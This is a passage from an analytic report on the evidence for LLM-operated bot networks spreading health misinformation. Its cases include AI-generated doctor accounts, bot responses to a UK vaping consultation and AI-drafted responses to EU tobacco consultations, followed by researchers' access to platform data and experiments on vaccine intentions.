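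Maldita.es has good evidence that the fruit video was AI-generated. Google's Gemini detected SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google embeds in the output of its AI tools. A negative result would have been only weak evidence against this, because other companies' video generators don't add Google's watermark. Some deception is plain without a technical test. One account was called "Dra Barbara", but its profile picture carried the name "Dr K. Smith".

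None of this establishes that an LLM operated the accounts. The watermark is evidence of how someone made the video, but not of who wrote the script, uploaded the file or answered the comments. A person could have written a script about fruit, pasted it into a video generator and posted the result by hand. An LLM may well have written many of the scripts, since the operators were using AI for the pictures. If so, the accounts would count as LLM-operated in the broad sense, but proving it would require the operators' files or an AI company's records.

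The evidence of coordination is also incomplete. An English-language account and a Spanish-language one both sent users to the same €29.59 supplement on Amazon, so one operator may have run both. But unrelated sellers often promote the same product for a commission, and anyone can copy a format that attracts followers. The 232 accounts could be one network, several small ones or dozens of competing businesses. A shared payment account or administrator would be much stronger evidence of a link than a shared style.

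The accounts had 81.5 million followers in total, an average of about 351,000 each, far more than the few dozen of a typical fox8 bot. The total counts someone who follows five of the accounts five times, and it may include fake followers, but it is large enough that many real people probably saw the advice. These accounts sought attention openly, so they had little use for the techniques that help a social bot pass as an ordinary user.

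### A vaping consultation in the UK

From October to December 2023, the UK government asked the public about proposals to phase out smoking and reduce vaping among young people. It received 118,756 responses. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that officials judged 90,835 of them to be fraudulent and from automated programs, excluded them, and analysed the other 27,921.

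Officials gave two reasons for judging the responses fraudulent. The data in them did not fit the path that a person takes through the form, and many were duplicates that arrived at high frequency from a small number of IP addresses. The department did not disclose its exact tests, but one possible example of the first problem is a skipped question. A web form may require an answer to one question before showing the next. A program that sends answers straight to the server can skip that question, leaving a combination of answers that the form would never have produced.

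Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath examined the case in a short paper in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) describes their findings in detail. All but two of the flagged responses answered only three questions, and over 99.9% of those responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If the department had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions. Among the valid responses, 79.6% supported restrictions and 18% opposed them.

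These percentages also make it possible to work out how much the result depends on the department's judgement. People could skip questions, so let $g$ be the number of valid respondents who answered this one. Then

$$\frac{90{,}800+0.18\,g}{90{,}800+g}=0.813$$

which gives about 26,800. Roughly 21,300 of them supported restrictions and 4,800 opposed them. For opponents to outnumber supporters, about 16,500 of the flagged responses would have to be genuine, or 18% of the total. An error that large is possible in principle, as the audits of Botometer showed, but it is unlikely for duplicate responses from a few addresses that also did not fit the form.

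Outsiders have not been able to check the classification. Maani and Gilmore used freedom of information law to request all the responses, and the department refused because of the cost. It then refused a narrower request because it considered the metadata exempt on national security and law enforcement grounds. The researchers eventually received a summary table and a file of answers, which were not enough to verify it.

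There is no evidence that an LLM was used in this case. The consultation had 27 boxes for written comments of up to 300 words each, where an LLM would have been useful, but the flagged responses left every box empty. A simple script could have sent all 90,835 responses, and Maani and Gilmore do not state what technology produced them. The description of the senders as "AI bots" comes from the Guardian's coverage.

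The researchers also could not identify the sender. They suspect a coordinated campaign because of the scale and one-sidedness of the responses, and note that the tobacco industry has organised mass responses before. In an earlier UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. But the vaping industry also had an interest in disposable vapes, and one person with a script could have sent the responses without a sponsor. The form asked respondents to disclose links to the tobacco industry but not to the vaping industry. Maani and Gilmore recommend asking explicitly about conflicts of interest, although someone willing to send 90,000 fake responses would presumably not disclose them truthfully.

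The case also does not fit the term "health misinformation" neatly, because the bots made no medical claim. They expressed an opinion, opposition to a ban on disposable vapes, and gave a false impression of how many people held it. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls the paper the first peer-reviewed proof that bots had flooded an official consultation on health policy.

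There are also reports of earlier interference that are not peer-reviewed. The Washington Examiner's *FDA hit with bot-generated wave of fake comments on flavored vapor products* describes a surge of suspicious comments to the US Food and Drug Administration during a consultation that drew more than 525,000. Regulator Watch, a group that follows vaping regulation, identified the comments by their repeated phrases. One phrase was about how quickly e-cigarettes had become popular among teenagers, which sounds more like an argument for restrictions than against them.

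Davey (2023), in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*, reports that 26% of individual vapers' submissions to an Australian consultation contained wording from an industry campaign's template. Real people can copy a template, so the repeated wording shows that someone organised a campaign but not whether anyone used bots, which makes it weaker evidence than the UK department had.

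### AI-written responses to EU consultations

In 2026 the European Commission asked for views on tightening its rules on tobacco products and advertising, including those on vapes, heated tobacco and nicotine pouches. It received more than 80,000 responses, while 97% of similar consultations get fewer than 1,000. The Dutch journalism platform Pointer ran over 65,000 of the responses, from fifteen countries, through Pangram, an AI-text detector. *Philip Morris rejects press claims it 'rigged' the EU tobacco consultation* (Torbidoni, 2026) reports that the detector classified 35% as AI-written, and 71% of the 786 Dutch responses.

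The unusual volume by itself is weak evidence of LLM use. A 2010 consultation on the same directive, held long before LLMs could have written the responses, drew more than 85,000 contributions, many of them from industry campaigns in Poland and Italy. Pangram's results are better evidence. Even if the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human-written responses, those errors would account for at most 3,250 of the roughly 22,500 it flagged. False positives distort this count much less than they do many bot counts because such a large share of the texts seems to be AI-written.

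Investigators also know that many of the texts came from a tool promoted by the tobacco company Philip Morris International. The company put up posters in tobacco shops with the slogan "Your Voice Your Choice" and a QR code. *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* (Dutch News, 2026) reports that the code led to the tool, which asked multiple-choice questions and then offered to write a first-person text for the user to send to the Commission. A motion in the Dutch parliament, *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s* (Synhaeve, 2026), stated that British American Tobacco had used a similar tool.

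Estimates vary as to what share of the AI-written responses came from the Philip Morris tool. The National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) attributes almost all of them to the tool in one passage and a large majority in another. Torbidoni quotes a more limited statement from Pointer, that the vast majority of the Dutch responses appeared to be linked to the company's campaign. Elsewhere, some people may have just asked a chatbot for help.

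The dispute is mainly about whose opinions these texts expressed. Philip Morris said that users controlled their responses throughout and could edit the text before sending it. It accused anti-tobacco lobbyists of trying to discredit thousands of citizens. Its reply has some merit, because a real vaper who opposes a flavour ban and sends a response is expressing their own opinion, even if an LLM wrote every word. None of the published evidence shows that the company submitted responses automatically or invented the people who sent them.

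The tool offered users eleven aspects of the rules to mark as important, and only one of them favoured stricter regulation. According to the National Committee Against Smoking, itself a campaign group, researchers found at least 50 cases in which the tool added arguments against regulation that the user had not chosen. The company's name appeared only in small print. A Commission official would have seen a citizen's personal statement, with no sign that a tobacco company's software had drafted it. The campaign hid the company's part in what people sent, though "fake citizens" is too strong a description of the people who used the tool.

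On 7 August 2026 the Dutch advertising watchdog ruled against the campaign under the country's ban on tobacco advertising (National Committee Against Smoking, *Netherlands*, 2026). The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether the responses were genuine.

An EU consultation on tobacco taxes closed in October 2025 with 18,480 responses. The National Committee Against Smoking's *A public consultation on the revision of the tobacco taxation directive* (2025) relays a claim that actors linked to the tobacco industry had automatically generated about half of them. The claim came from Impact Unfiltered, a firm that opposes industry lobbying. Nearly 8,000 responses argued that higher taxes would encourage illicit trade, and more than 6,000 mentioned "harm reduction".

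*Disengaging from the stakeholders*, an opinion article in The Critic, argues that the respondents were real consumers. It cites an analysis by Clearing the Air, a harm reduction website, which found little repeated text and no suspicious bursts of submissions. Respondents also had to create an account with an email address and two-factor verification. The analysis did find some coordination, with consumers and retailers sharing the link and in a few cases suggesting what to write.

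On this consultation, the counterclaim is stronger than the original accusation. Thousands of vapers could easily think of the illicit-trade argument on their own or hear it from a shopkeeper. The two sides also disagree on how many responses contain the two phrases. Clearing the Air found each phrase in fewer than 1,500. Translation may explain part of the gap, as 68% of responses came from France, Italy and Sweden, and an analyst has to decide which French or Swedish expressions count as "illicit trade".

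Still, the lack of repeated text is weak evidence against LLM use, since an LLM can word every response differently. The verification requirement is better evidence against a crude script like the one in the UK, though a determined person could create many email accounts. Neither side has published evidence that settles how many people submitted the 18,480 responses.

### From consultation forms to social media accounts

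The organiser of a consultation knows exactly how many responses arrived and can see the technical record of each, so the UK department could calculate how the suspicious ones affected the total. By contrast, researchers who study a vaccine debate on X rarely have a complete set of posts, and they have no official result to recalculate without the bots.

The evidence does not apply to social media accounts. A form response is a single action with no followers, posting history or network of friends, so an operator doesn't have to keep a persona convincing for months or answer people who reply. The 90,833 UK responses that answered three questions also listed social media as where the respondent had heard about the consultation. The same program produced that answer and the others, so it is not evidence that a social media campaign took place.

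A burst of identical forms from one IP address is easy to recognise as automated, whereas an account on X can post at ordinary intervals and behave like the accounts around it. A script that fails on a government form might therefore come from an operator who runs convincing accounts elsewhere, or from one with no social media accounts at all. The Philip Morris tool could give thousands of real people LLM-written text without operating any accounts.

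### Why missing proof is weak evidence

None of these investigations proved the existence of a large network of LLM-operated accounts spreading health misinformation. The AI doctors come closest, but the missing evidence about who wrote their scripts and who controlled the accounts is exactly what such a proof would require. How much this should lower the estimated probability that a network exists depends on how likely investigators would have been to find and publish one. If $p$ is that chance, and investigators never "prove" a network that isn't there, the lack of proof changes the odds to

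$$\text{new odds}=(1-p)\times\text{old odds}$$

Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that at least one such network exists. If investigators would have exposed it 90% of the time, finding none lowers that probability to about 9%. If they would have exposed it only 20% of the time, it falls only to about 44%.

The Philippines campaign suggests that even careless operators can have a low chance of early public exposure. Facebook's staff told the military in the summer of 2020 that they had easily identified its fake accounts, and a Pentagon audit later found that the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, had taken inadequate steps to hide the accounts' origin. Stanford researchers publicly flagged some of the accounts in 2022, but the campaign's anti-vaccine purpose became public only when Reuters published its investigation in June 2024, four years after the campaign began.

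A campaign's size and method also affect how likely it is to be exposed. A network of 100,000 accounts pushing one cancer cure would probably attract attention sooner than 200 accounts in patients' groups. Operators who run open-weight models on their own computers are also harder to find. Maani told the Guardian that "what we can't catch, we don't know about", making a similar point about consultations.

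That argument is limited, because evidence would also be lacking if no such network existed. Health sellers may have little reason to build one. A convincing patient persona takes months to establish, while the pages in Maldita.es' investigation gained millions of followers with openly posted videos and sent them straight to a shop. A government that wants to discredit a rival's vaccine has a stronger reason to hide behind ordinary-looking accounts, as the US military did in 2020, and LLMs have since made those accounts much cheaper to run.

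## Who can see the data that detection needs

Outsiders could not check X's announcement about 200,000 Chinese accounts, or the UK health department's decision to exclude most responses to its vaping consultation, because X and the department withheld most of the relevant records. The same problem affects most attempts to identify LLM-operated accounts. Different organisations hold different kinds of evidence, and outside researchers have the least.

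| Record | Who has it | What it can help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | The company that supplies the model, or only the operator if the model runs on the operator's own computer | Whether an LLM writes the posts or chooses the actions |
| Network addresses, devices and login times | The platform | Whether one operator controls several accounts |
| Posts displayed to each user | The platform | How many people saw the content |
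| Removed posts and reasons for removal | The platform | What earlier campaigns looked like |
| Public posts, profiles and follower counts | Anyone, a page at a time; in bulk, the platform and those it admits | Writing style, account history and coordination |

Anthropic could see a Kenyan operator ask for 50 tweets at a time, but not who read them. When 50 accounts log in from one computer, a platform can detect the shared login but can't see whether a person or Claude wrote the posts. Companies sometimes exchange tips. Schroeder and colleagues propose a UN-backed observatory that would combine anonymised signals from platforms and model providers with reports from outside groups. Outside researchers mostly depend on public posts, which have become much harder to collect in bulk since 2023.

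### The end of free Twitter data

Most studies of bots in health debates used Twitter, which let researchers collect tweets for free through its API, an interface that programs use to request data. On 2 February 2023, Twitter announced that free access would end a week later. *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research* (Hendrix, 2023) reports that Elon Musk, the company's new owner, suggested charging $100 a month and said the aim was to limit abuse by "scammers & opinion manipulators".

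The $100 tier allowed 10,000 posts a month. *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023) cites a letter from a coalition of researchers, who said this was 0.3% of what they could previously collect free in a day. Botometer used 200 tweets per account, so $100 would have paid for about 50 accounts a month. At that rate, checking the 102,844 accounts in Zhang's vaccine study would have taken more than 170 years. An opinion piece in The Hill put the cost of running tools such as Botometer at up to $42,000 a month.

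The new prices didn't fit Musk's stated aim well. According to Indicator, the new free tier let programs post a small number of tweets but not retrieve any. The operator of a small bot could therefore keep posting for free, while a researcher looking for that bot had to pay to retrieve tweets.

Botometer's live service ended about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its successor, Botometer X, is of little use for finding LLM-operated accounts. Indiana University explains that the tool's archived scores describe how accounts behaved when the scores were calculated, so they don't reflect behavior since the live service ended. To get a new score, users have to supply the tweets themselves, which are the main expense.

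In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which had been researchers' main tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Researchers now have to apply to use the Meta Content Library.

### Public data under EU law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers their strongest legal claim to platform data. It applies to "very large" platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million users in the EU. Paragraph 12 requires them to give researchers data that is already publicly accessible on their sites. According to the European Commission (2025), applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data, and request only what they need to study "systemic risks". Those risks include harm to public health (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026),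 so a study of vaccine bots should qualify.

Researchers apply directly to the platform, and each platform sets its own terms. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, describe the two most important programmes:

| Term | Meta Content Library | TikTok Research API |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts left out | Those with fewer than 100 followers | Those of users under 18 |
| Delay | Up to 4 days for new accounts and their posts | Up to 48 hours for new videos |
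| Quota | 1,000 queries and 500,000 records a week, and 500,000 comments | 1,000 requests and 100,000 records a day |
| View counts | Updated daily to weekly | Up to ten days out of date |
| Deletion | Researchers delete items that Meta lists as invalid | Researchers refresh the data every 30 days and delete what has gone |
| Linking to other data | Only with written approval | Not for individual users or devices |

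Neither programme supplies live streams or Stories, which disappear after a day. X sells bulk access for $5,000 a month or more and has promised to make access free for eligible researchers. Reddit became a "very large" platform only in August 2026. The Act gives newly designated services four months to comply, so Reddit's duties to researchers begin around December.

To find out how much the research tools omit, Bekavac and Mayer set up two fake accounts to browse political content, one on Instagram's Explore feed during the 2024 US election campaign and one on TikTok's For You feed around the 2025 German election. A program recorded everything the platforms sent to these accounts, more than 4,000 posts. The research tools could supply about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

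The Instagram figure is out of date because it reflects an earlier rule that limited full access to accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta lowered the minimum to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. Bekavac and Mayer calculate that the current minimum excludes only 2.5% of the posts. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) still cited the older figure in July 2026.

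For bot research, however, the 2.5% figure understates the gap, because it comes from posts that Instagram had chosen to recommend, mostly from accounts with a large following. An Instagram account with 74 followers, the average for a fox8 bot, would be missing from the library, as would the account of an ordinary parent with a few dozen followers. The AI-generated doctors on Facebook, with their huge audiences, would be well above the limit. The library is therefore better suited to studying accounts that openly seek attention than small personas trying to blend in.

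TikTok's programme has other gaps. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) found that the API failed to return videos from at least 1% of creators, as well as almost 10,000 advertisements, with no explanation. Posts also disappear quickly. When Bekavac and Mayer looked again on 4 March 2025, 23% of the videos their account had seen were no longer available, including 46% of the political videos and 21% of the rest. Bekavac and Palmieri attribute many of the removals to rule violations, but TikTok gives no reasons, and users also delete their own videos. Many of the missing videos had been played more than 100,000 times.

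### Methods the terms rule out

Researchers usually have to analyse the data inside a computing environment that the platform controls or approves. The platform may need to approve their code, and reviewers check the results before researchers can export anything. A health researcher therefore can't simply send 50,000 posts to a commercial AI-text detector such as Pangram, and could install a detector inside the environment only if the platform allowed the software.

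The tools also omit evidence that the platforms already send to ordinary users' browsers. For one Instagram post, Bekavac and Mayer counted 236 data fields in the browser and 100 in the Content Library's API. Some of the missing fields, judging by their names, record whether Instagram detected AI-generated content or restricted sharing. Meta doesn't document these fields, so their meaning is uncertain, but researchers could at least use them to decide which posts to examine first.

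Coordination detectors compare many accounts at once, so quotas and delays affect them more than they affect detectors that examine one account at a time. If Meta removes a botnet within three days, the botnet's posts may never reach the library. The ban on linking data makes it hard to follow a campaign from one platform to another. Meta replaces account and post identifiers with its own codes and doesn't let researchers look up a post by its web address. If OpenAI published the address of a suspicious Instagram post, researchers would have to search for the post by other means, such as its text.

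The terms also make it hard to check a detector. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser scored 4,134 Twitter accounts every day for three months. At one query per account, the same audit on Instagram would need 28,938 queries a week, but Meta allows 1,000. When a platform removes a bot network, researchers must also delete their copies of the network's posts, even though they need data from confirmed bots to train and test detectors. If every team followed these rules, a public dataset like fox8-23 could hardly exist for Instagram or TikTok.

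### Requests for non-public data

Paragraph 4 of Article 40 lets "vetted" researchers request data that the public can't see. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) gives exposure logs and moderation records as examples. Exposure logs could show how many people a bot's post reached, which Dunn's team could only estimate from whom users followed. To study coordination, a team could request a list of accounts that had shared a device, with codes replacing the device identifiers.

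Applicants for vetted status must meet the conditions for public data and also belong to a research institution. The process has several stages:

1. The researcher checks whether public data would be enough, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* advises. Coimisiún na Meán is the Irish regulator responsible for most large platforms, because they have their EU headquarters in Ireland.
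2. The researcher applies through an EU portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the platform's.
3. The regulator in the platform's country decides, normally within 80 working days. An opinion from the researcher's own regulator is not binding.
4. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data.
5. The platform can ask for changes, and the two sides can go to mediation. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, adds that the researcher can lose access at any time for breaking its terms.

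On 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi's team applied for TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 election. On 19 February 2026 they learned that they had failed five of the seven criteria. According to *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026), they had not proved their status as researchers, although they worked full time at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They had also said too little about data security, their independence from commercial interests, and why they needed data for the periods they had chosen.

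They now advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A large medical school might manage that, but a small charity that studies misinformation in patient groups would struggle.

Regulators had received 49 applications for data access from researchers by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that no researcher had obtained access at that point, so the published research on bots in health debates has so far not used data obtained through this route. The low numbers don't show that the route has failed, because applications take months even when they go well.

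When the Commission added Reddit to its list in August 2026, it also designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. In principle, vetted researchers could eventually use the same route to request records from OpenAI as well as from X or Meta. It is unclear whether a request could cover a suspected campaign's prompts, since ChatGPT was listed for its search functions.

### The decision against X

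On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the Act. Of that, €40 million was for obstructing researchers' access to public data, and the rest was for X's paid "verified" badges and its advertising archive.

US lawmakers published the reasoning behind the decision to fine X in January 2026. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) found that X had no procedure for assessing applications during the first five months of the access rule, and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X had three employees working on applications part time. It also rejected applicants for living outside the EU and for studying how bad actors used the site instead of how the site worked. The second ground would exclude most research on bots.

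The Commission rejected both grounds. It also said that applicants for public data need no institutional affiliation and that X could not charge them without offering an alternative. A researcher in Ohio can therefore qualify, but the research has to help explain risks in the EU. A study of a measles rumour that spread in both Ohio and Ireland could meet that test, though a study of Ohio alone probably could not.

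One group of researchers got a quicker result in court. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit organisation, API access without quotas until 30 June (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). The organisation wanted to study threats to Hungary's election, including bot networks (Hausfeld, *Data access under the DSA*). The order covered only one organisation for about four months, but others can cite it if X refuses them access.

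On 16 July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to correct its breaches of the Digital Services Act. Under the plan, described in the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will process applications faster, provide public data free of charge, and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping (using a program to collect data from its pages). A month earlier, the board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, so free access may still be incomplete in late 2026. The Commission has also preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach of the public-data rule.

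X's plan gives little detail about what data researchers will receive once X admits them. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X promises "appropriate volumes of data" without defining the phrase, and that the Act doesn't define "publicly accessible" either. They want the auditor to compare the data from X's API with what users see, as their own study did for Instagram and TikTok. This would test researchers' access far better than checking that X has an application form.

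### Privacy, abuse and scraping

X told the Commission that it turned away researchers outside the EU because of data protection. The Commission replied that X had to make sure any transfer abroad complied with EU privacy law. Bekavac and Palmieri add that the data could hardly have been too sensitive for researchers, because X sold equivalent data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

Their reply refutes X's position, but it doesn't settle the privacy question. Although companies can already buy posts about people's illnesses, giving those posts to more people could still do harm. Goanta and Iamnitchi mention Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. Health research adds its own risks, because a dataset for detecting bots in an HIV forum would also be a list of people who may have HIV. Someone who deletes a post about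 a miscarriage has good reason to want every copy deleted, which is a fair argument for the deletion rules.

Removing names and other identifiers, the usual way to protect privacy, works badly for bot detection because an auditor needs to look at an account to judge whether a person runs it. A better compromise would let researchers keep the posts of confirmed bot networks in a secure environment while deleting those of ordinary users. Keeping posts by a fictitious person doesn't violate anyone's privacy, although researchers should delete any stolen photographs.

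Platforms also object to the work of providing data. According to *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (Stanciuc, 2026), the three companies challenged data demands from Ofcom, the UK regulator, in October 2026, and X called them the most burdensome it had received from any regulator. The dispute is about a regulator's powers, but the same objection applies to researchers' access. It is weakest for public data that a platform already sells through a working API, and stronger for internal records that engineers would have to extract and anonymise for each project.

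Scraping could spare platforms some of that work, and it lets researchers check whether an official tool is complete. Bekavac and Mayer could measure the gaps in the tools only because their program had recorded what the fake accounts saw. But to a platform, a researcher's fake account looks much like the automated accounts it is trying to remove, and an unknown scraper could belong to a researcher or to a company collecting images of faces. Bekavac and Mayer suggest that platforms recognise approved researchers by their network addresses or give them special accounts, which would solve most of this problem.

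In its decision against X, the Commission said that a contract forbidding eligible researchers from scraping public data contradicts Article 40. Marsh and Seiling conclude that such researchers can start scraping without permission, but that a platform may still block them until they prove they are eligible. X has promised only to change its terms, not to refrain from technical blocking.

### Verifying people instead

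If outsiders can't get the data to find bots, platforms could instead ask users to prove that they are people. A paid badge doesn't prove this. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reports the Commission's finding that anyone could buy X's "verified" status without a meaningful identity check. The operator of an LLM persona can therefore buy a badge, which now makes it a poor clue for detectors too.

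An identity check against a passport would be harder to fake, but the platform or its contractor would then know who had written each post. Privacy-preserving proof of personhood tries to avoid this. In a common design, an issuer first confirms that someone is a real person who has not enrolled before. World, a company that scans people's irises, does this with a biometric check. The person's phone then creates a secret number $k$, and the issuer adds a scrambled version of it to a public list. When the person opens an account on site $s$, the phone calculates a tag

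$$t=H(k,s)$$

where $H$ is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The phone also sends a cryptographic proof that $k$ matches some entry on the list, without revealing which one. If the same person tries to open a second account, the site sees the same tag and can refuse. On another site the tag is different, so the two sites can't use it to link the person's accounts.

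The proof establishes that a person enrolled, but not that this person writes the posts. Someone could rent out a credential or lose it to a thief, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that attackers can hijack verified accounts. If an operator needs $N$ accounts, a site allows $m$ accounts per person, and a credential rents for $r$ a month, the cost is

$$\text{monthly cost}=\frac{N\,r}{m}$$

At an illustrative $5 a month and one account per person, 1,000 accounts would cost $5,000 a month and 100 accounts would cost $500. A $5,000 bill might deter a spammer whose accounts earn little, but $500 would hardly trouble a government or a company that sells political personas. Detectors are also most likely to miss small networks of convincing personas. For this reason, Schroeder and colleagues prioritize regulating the market in manipulation services.

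Verification also wouldn't have stopped several of the documented campaigns. The people who sent texts from Philip Morris's tool to the European Commission could have passed any identity check. An operator can also verify one account honestly and then let an LLM run it.

Labels for automated accounts depend on operators being honest. Schroeder and colleagues propose that companies disclose within 24 hours whether users are dealing with a person or a machine. A company can do that for its own chatbot, but for a covert account it would first have to detect the automation. Many creative bots already identify themselves in their profiles, but someone running a fake patient account to sell a cancer cure has good reason not to. Labels would still let researchers remove harmless bots from their counts without guessing.

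Much of the harm from compulsory verification would fall on people who discuss illness anonymously. If platforms checked passports, a data breach could connect users' real names to their posts about addiction, abortion or psychosis, and some people would stop posting rather than take that risk. Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people have no formal identity documents and that biometric checks carry privacy risks of their own.

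Even the cryptographic design has a drawback for patients. If a site allows one account per person, a teacher who posts there under her own name can't open a second account to ask about her HIV test. Allowing three accounts per person would solve her problem but also cut the operator's rental costs by two thirds.

Voluntary verification would let people stay anonymous, but platforms might then show unverified posts to fewer users. Schroeder and colleagues fear that as AI-written posts multiply, ranking systems and users will favour celebrities and accounts with badges over ordinary people. Favouring badges would be a poor defence against health misinformation, because verified accounts were a major source of low-credibility vaccine content in 2021, when Twitter still checked who was behind a badge.

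## Experiments and field studies on health beliefs

Even a confirmed LLM-operated account with a large audience may not change anyone's mind. Its effect depends on how much false health claims shift people's beliefs or behaviour, and on how much of their exposure to those claims comes from automated accounts. Randomised trials provide reasonable evidence on how much the claims shift people. A few posts of vaccine misinformation slightly lower people's stated intentions to get vaccinated, and a long conversation with an LLM can shift opinions considerably. There is much less evidence on how much exposure comes from automated accounts, so any estimate of their effect multiplies several uncertain numbers.

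### Vaccination intentions after a few false posts

Loomba and colleagues (2021) showed people in the UK and the US five social media posts containing misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes the result as a small decline in the number of people in both countries who would "definitely" get vaccinated. Because the researchers chose at random who saw the posts, they could attribute the decline to the misinformation rather than to the kind of person who seeks it out.

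The statement reviews other experiments with similar or weaker results. In one, people who read an anti-vaccine conspiracy theory were less likely to say they would immunise an imaginary child against a new disease. In another, false information about COVID-19 slightly reduced intentions to get vaccinated but didn't affect any other intention. The statement concludes that misinformation has, on average, a small effect on intentions.

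Small changes in intention may produce even smaller changes in behaviour. Someone who moves from "definitely" to "probably" counts towards the decline in Loomba's trial but may still get vaccinated. It is also uncertain whether reducing false beliefs changes people's intention to get vaccinated. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, which reports experiments from the summer of 2021, notes that earlier research had not settled this question.

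A survey that shows people five posts could overstate or understate the effect of social media. Survey participants are paid to read the posts, whereas people scrolling through a feed may skip them. But a feed can also repeat a claim for months, and the claim may come from someone the reader trusts.

### Flagged falsehoods and misleading news

In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) used crowdsourcing, machine learning and experiments with 18,725 people to estimate how each of 13,206 links about vaccines affected people's intention to get vaccinated. They then accounted for how many Facebook users had seen each link. A link's total effect is roughly its effect per view multiplied by its number of views, so a mildly discouraging story that many people see can do more harm than a blatant falsehood that few people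 see.

Unflagged Facebook links that encouraged doubts about vaccines had 46 times the total effect of links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*. The flagged links were more persuasive per view, so the unflagged links must have had more than 46 times as many views. One *Chicago Tribune* article reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that US health officials were investigating. More than 50 million Facebook users saw the article. According to CIDRAP's summary of the study, it received over six times as many views as all the flagged content combined.

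The ratio of 46 is more reliable than any estimate of the total harm. If people pay more attention to headlines in experiments than on Facebook, the estimated effects of flagged and unflagged links will both be too high, but the ratio between them may change little. In an exploratory calculation, Allen and colleagues estimated that up to 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the vaccine-sceptical content. That estimate depends much more than the ratio does on the assumption that people act on their stated intentions.

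The comparison is between types of content, not types of account, so it can't show how many views came from automated sharing. It suggests that an operator who wants to discourage vaccination might do better to spread accurate but alarming news stories than to invent false ones. A fact-checker would have little to flag in an accurate story about a death, and a search for false claims would miss the accounts spreading it.

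### Correlations with vaccine uptake

Some researchers have looked for effects outside experiments by comparing places. According to the psychologists' consensus statement, the amount of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation that Twitter users in a US county shared in early 2021 predicted changes in the county's rate of vaccine hesitancy two to six days later. Pierri and colleagues cite earlier research that linked exposure to misinformation with hesitancy among individuals, and more online misinformation with lower vaccination rates across populations.

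Correlations like these can arise even if misinformation persuades nobody. Suppose that people in half of a state's counties distrust the government. In those counties, 50% of adults get vaccinated and 3% of local tweets about vaccines contain misinformation. In the other counties, the figures are 70% and 1%. The counties with more misinformation have lower uptake, but distrust could cause both. Researchers can adjust for local voting patterns, income and education, but not for differences that nobody measured.

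The order of events in the county study makes it less likely that hesitancy caused the tweets, but both could still have had the same cause. If a local newspaper reports a severe side effect, people may tweet false claims about it that evening and express doubts in a survey a few days later. The study also compared counties, not individuals, so the people who saw the tweets may not be the ones who became hesitant.

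Pierri's team found that on a typical day in 2021, only 1.3% of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines linked to low-credibility websites, while 7.5% linked to mainstream news. These percentages count posts rather than views, and they leave out false claims made without a link. Still, they make it harder to believe that low-credibility links on Twitter explain large differences in vaccination between counties.

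### AI conversations about vaccines

Randomised trials of health chatbots mostly test whether an LLM can encourage vaccination. For *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK. Their children were old enough for the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine, which prevents most cervical cancers, but had not received it as far as the parents knew. Some parents talked to GPT-4o for at least three minutes. The researchers had told the model to encourage vaccination and had given it each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. Others read government leaflets or received no message.

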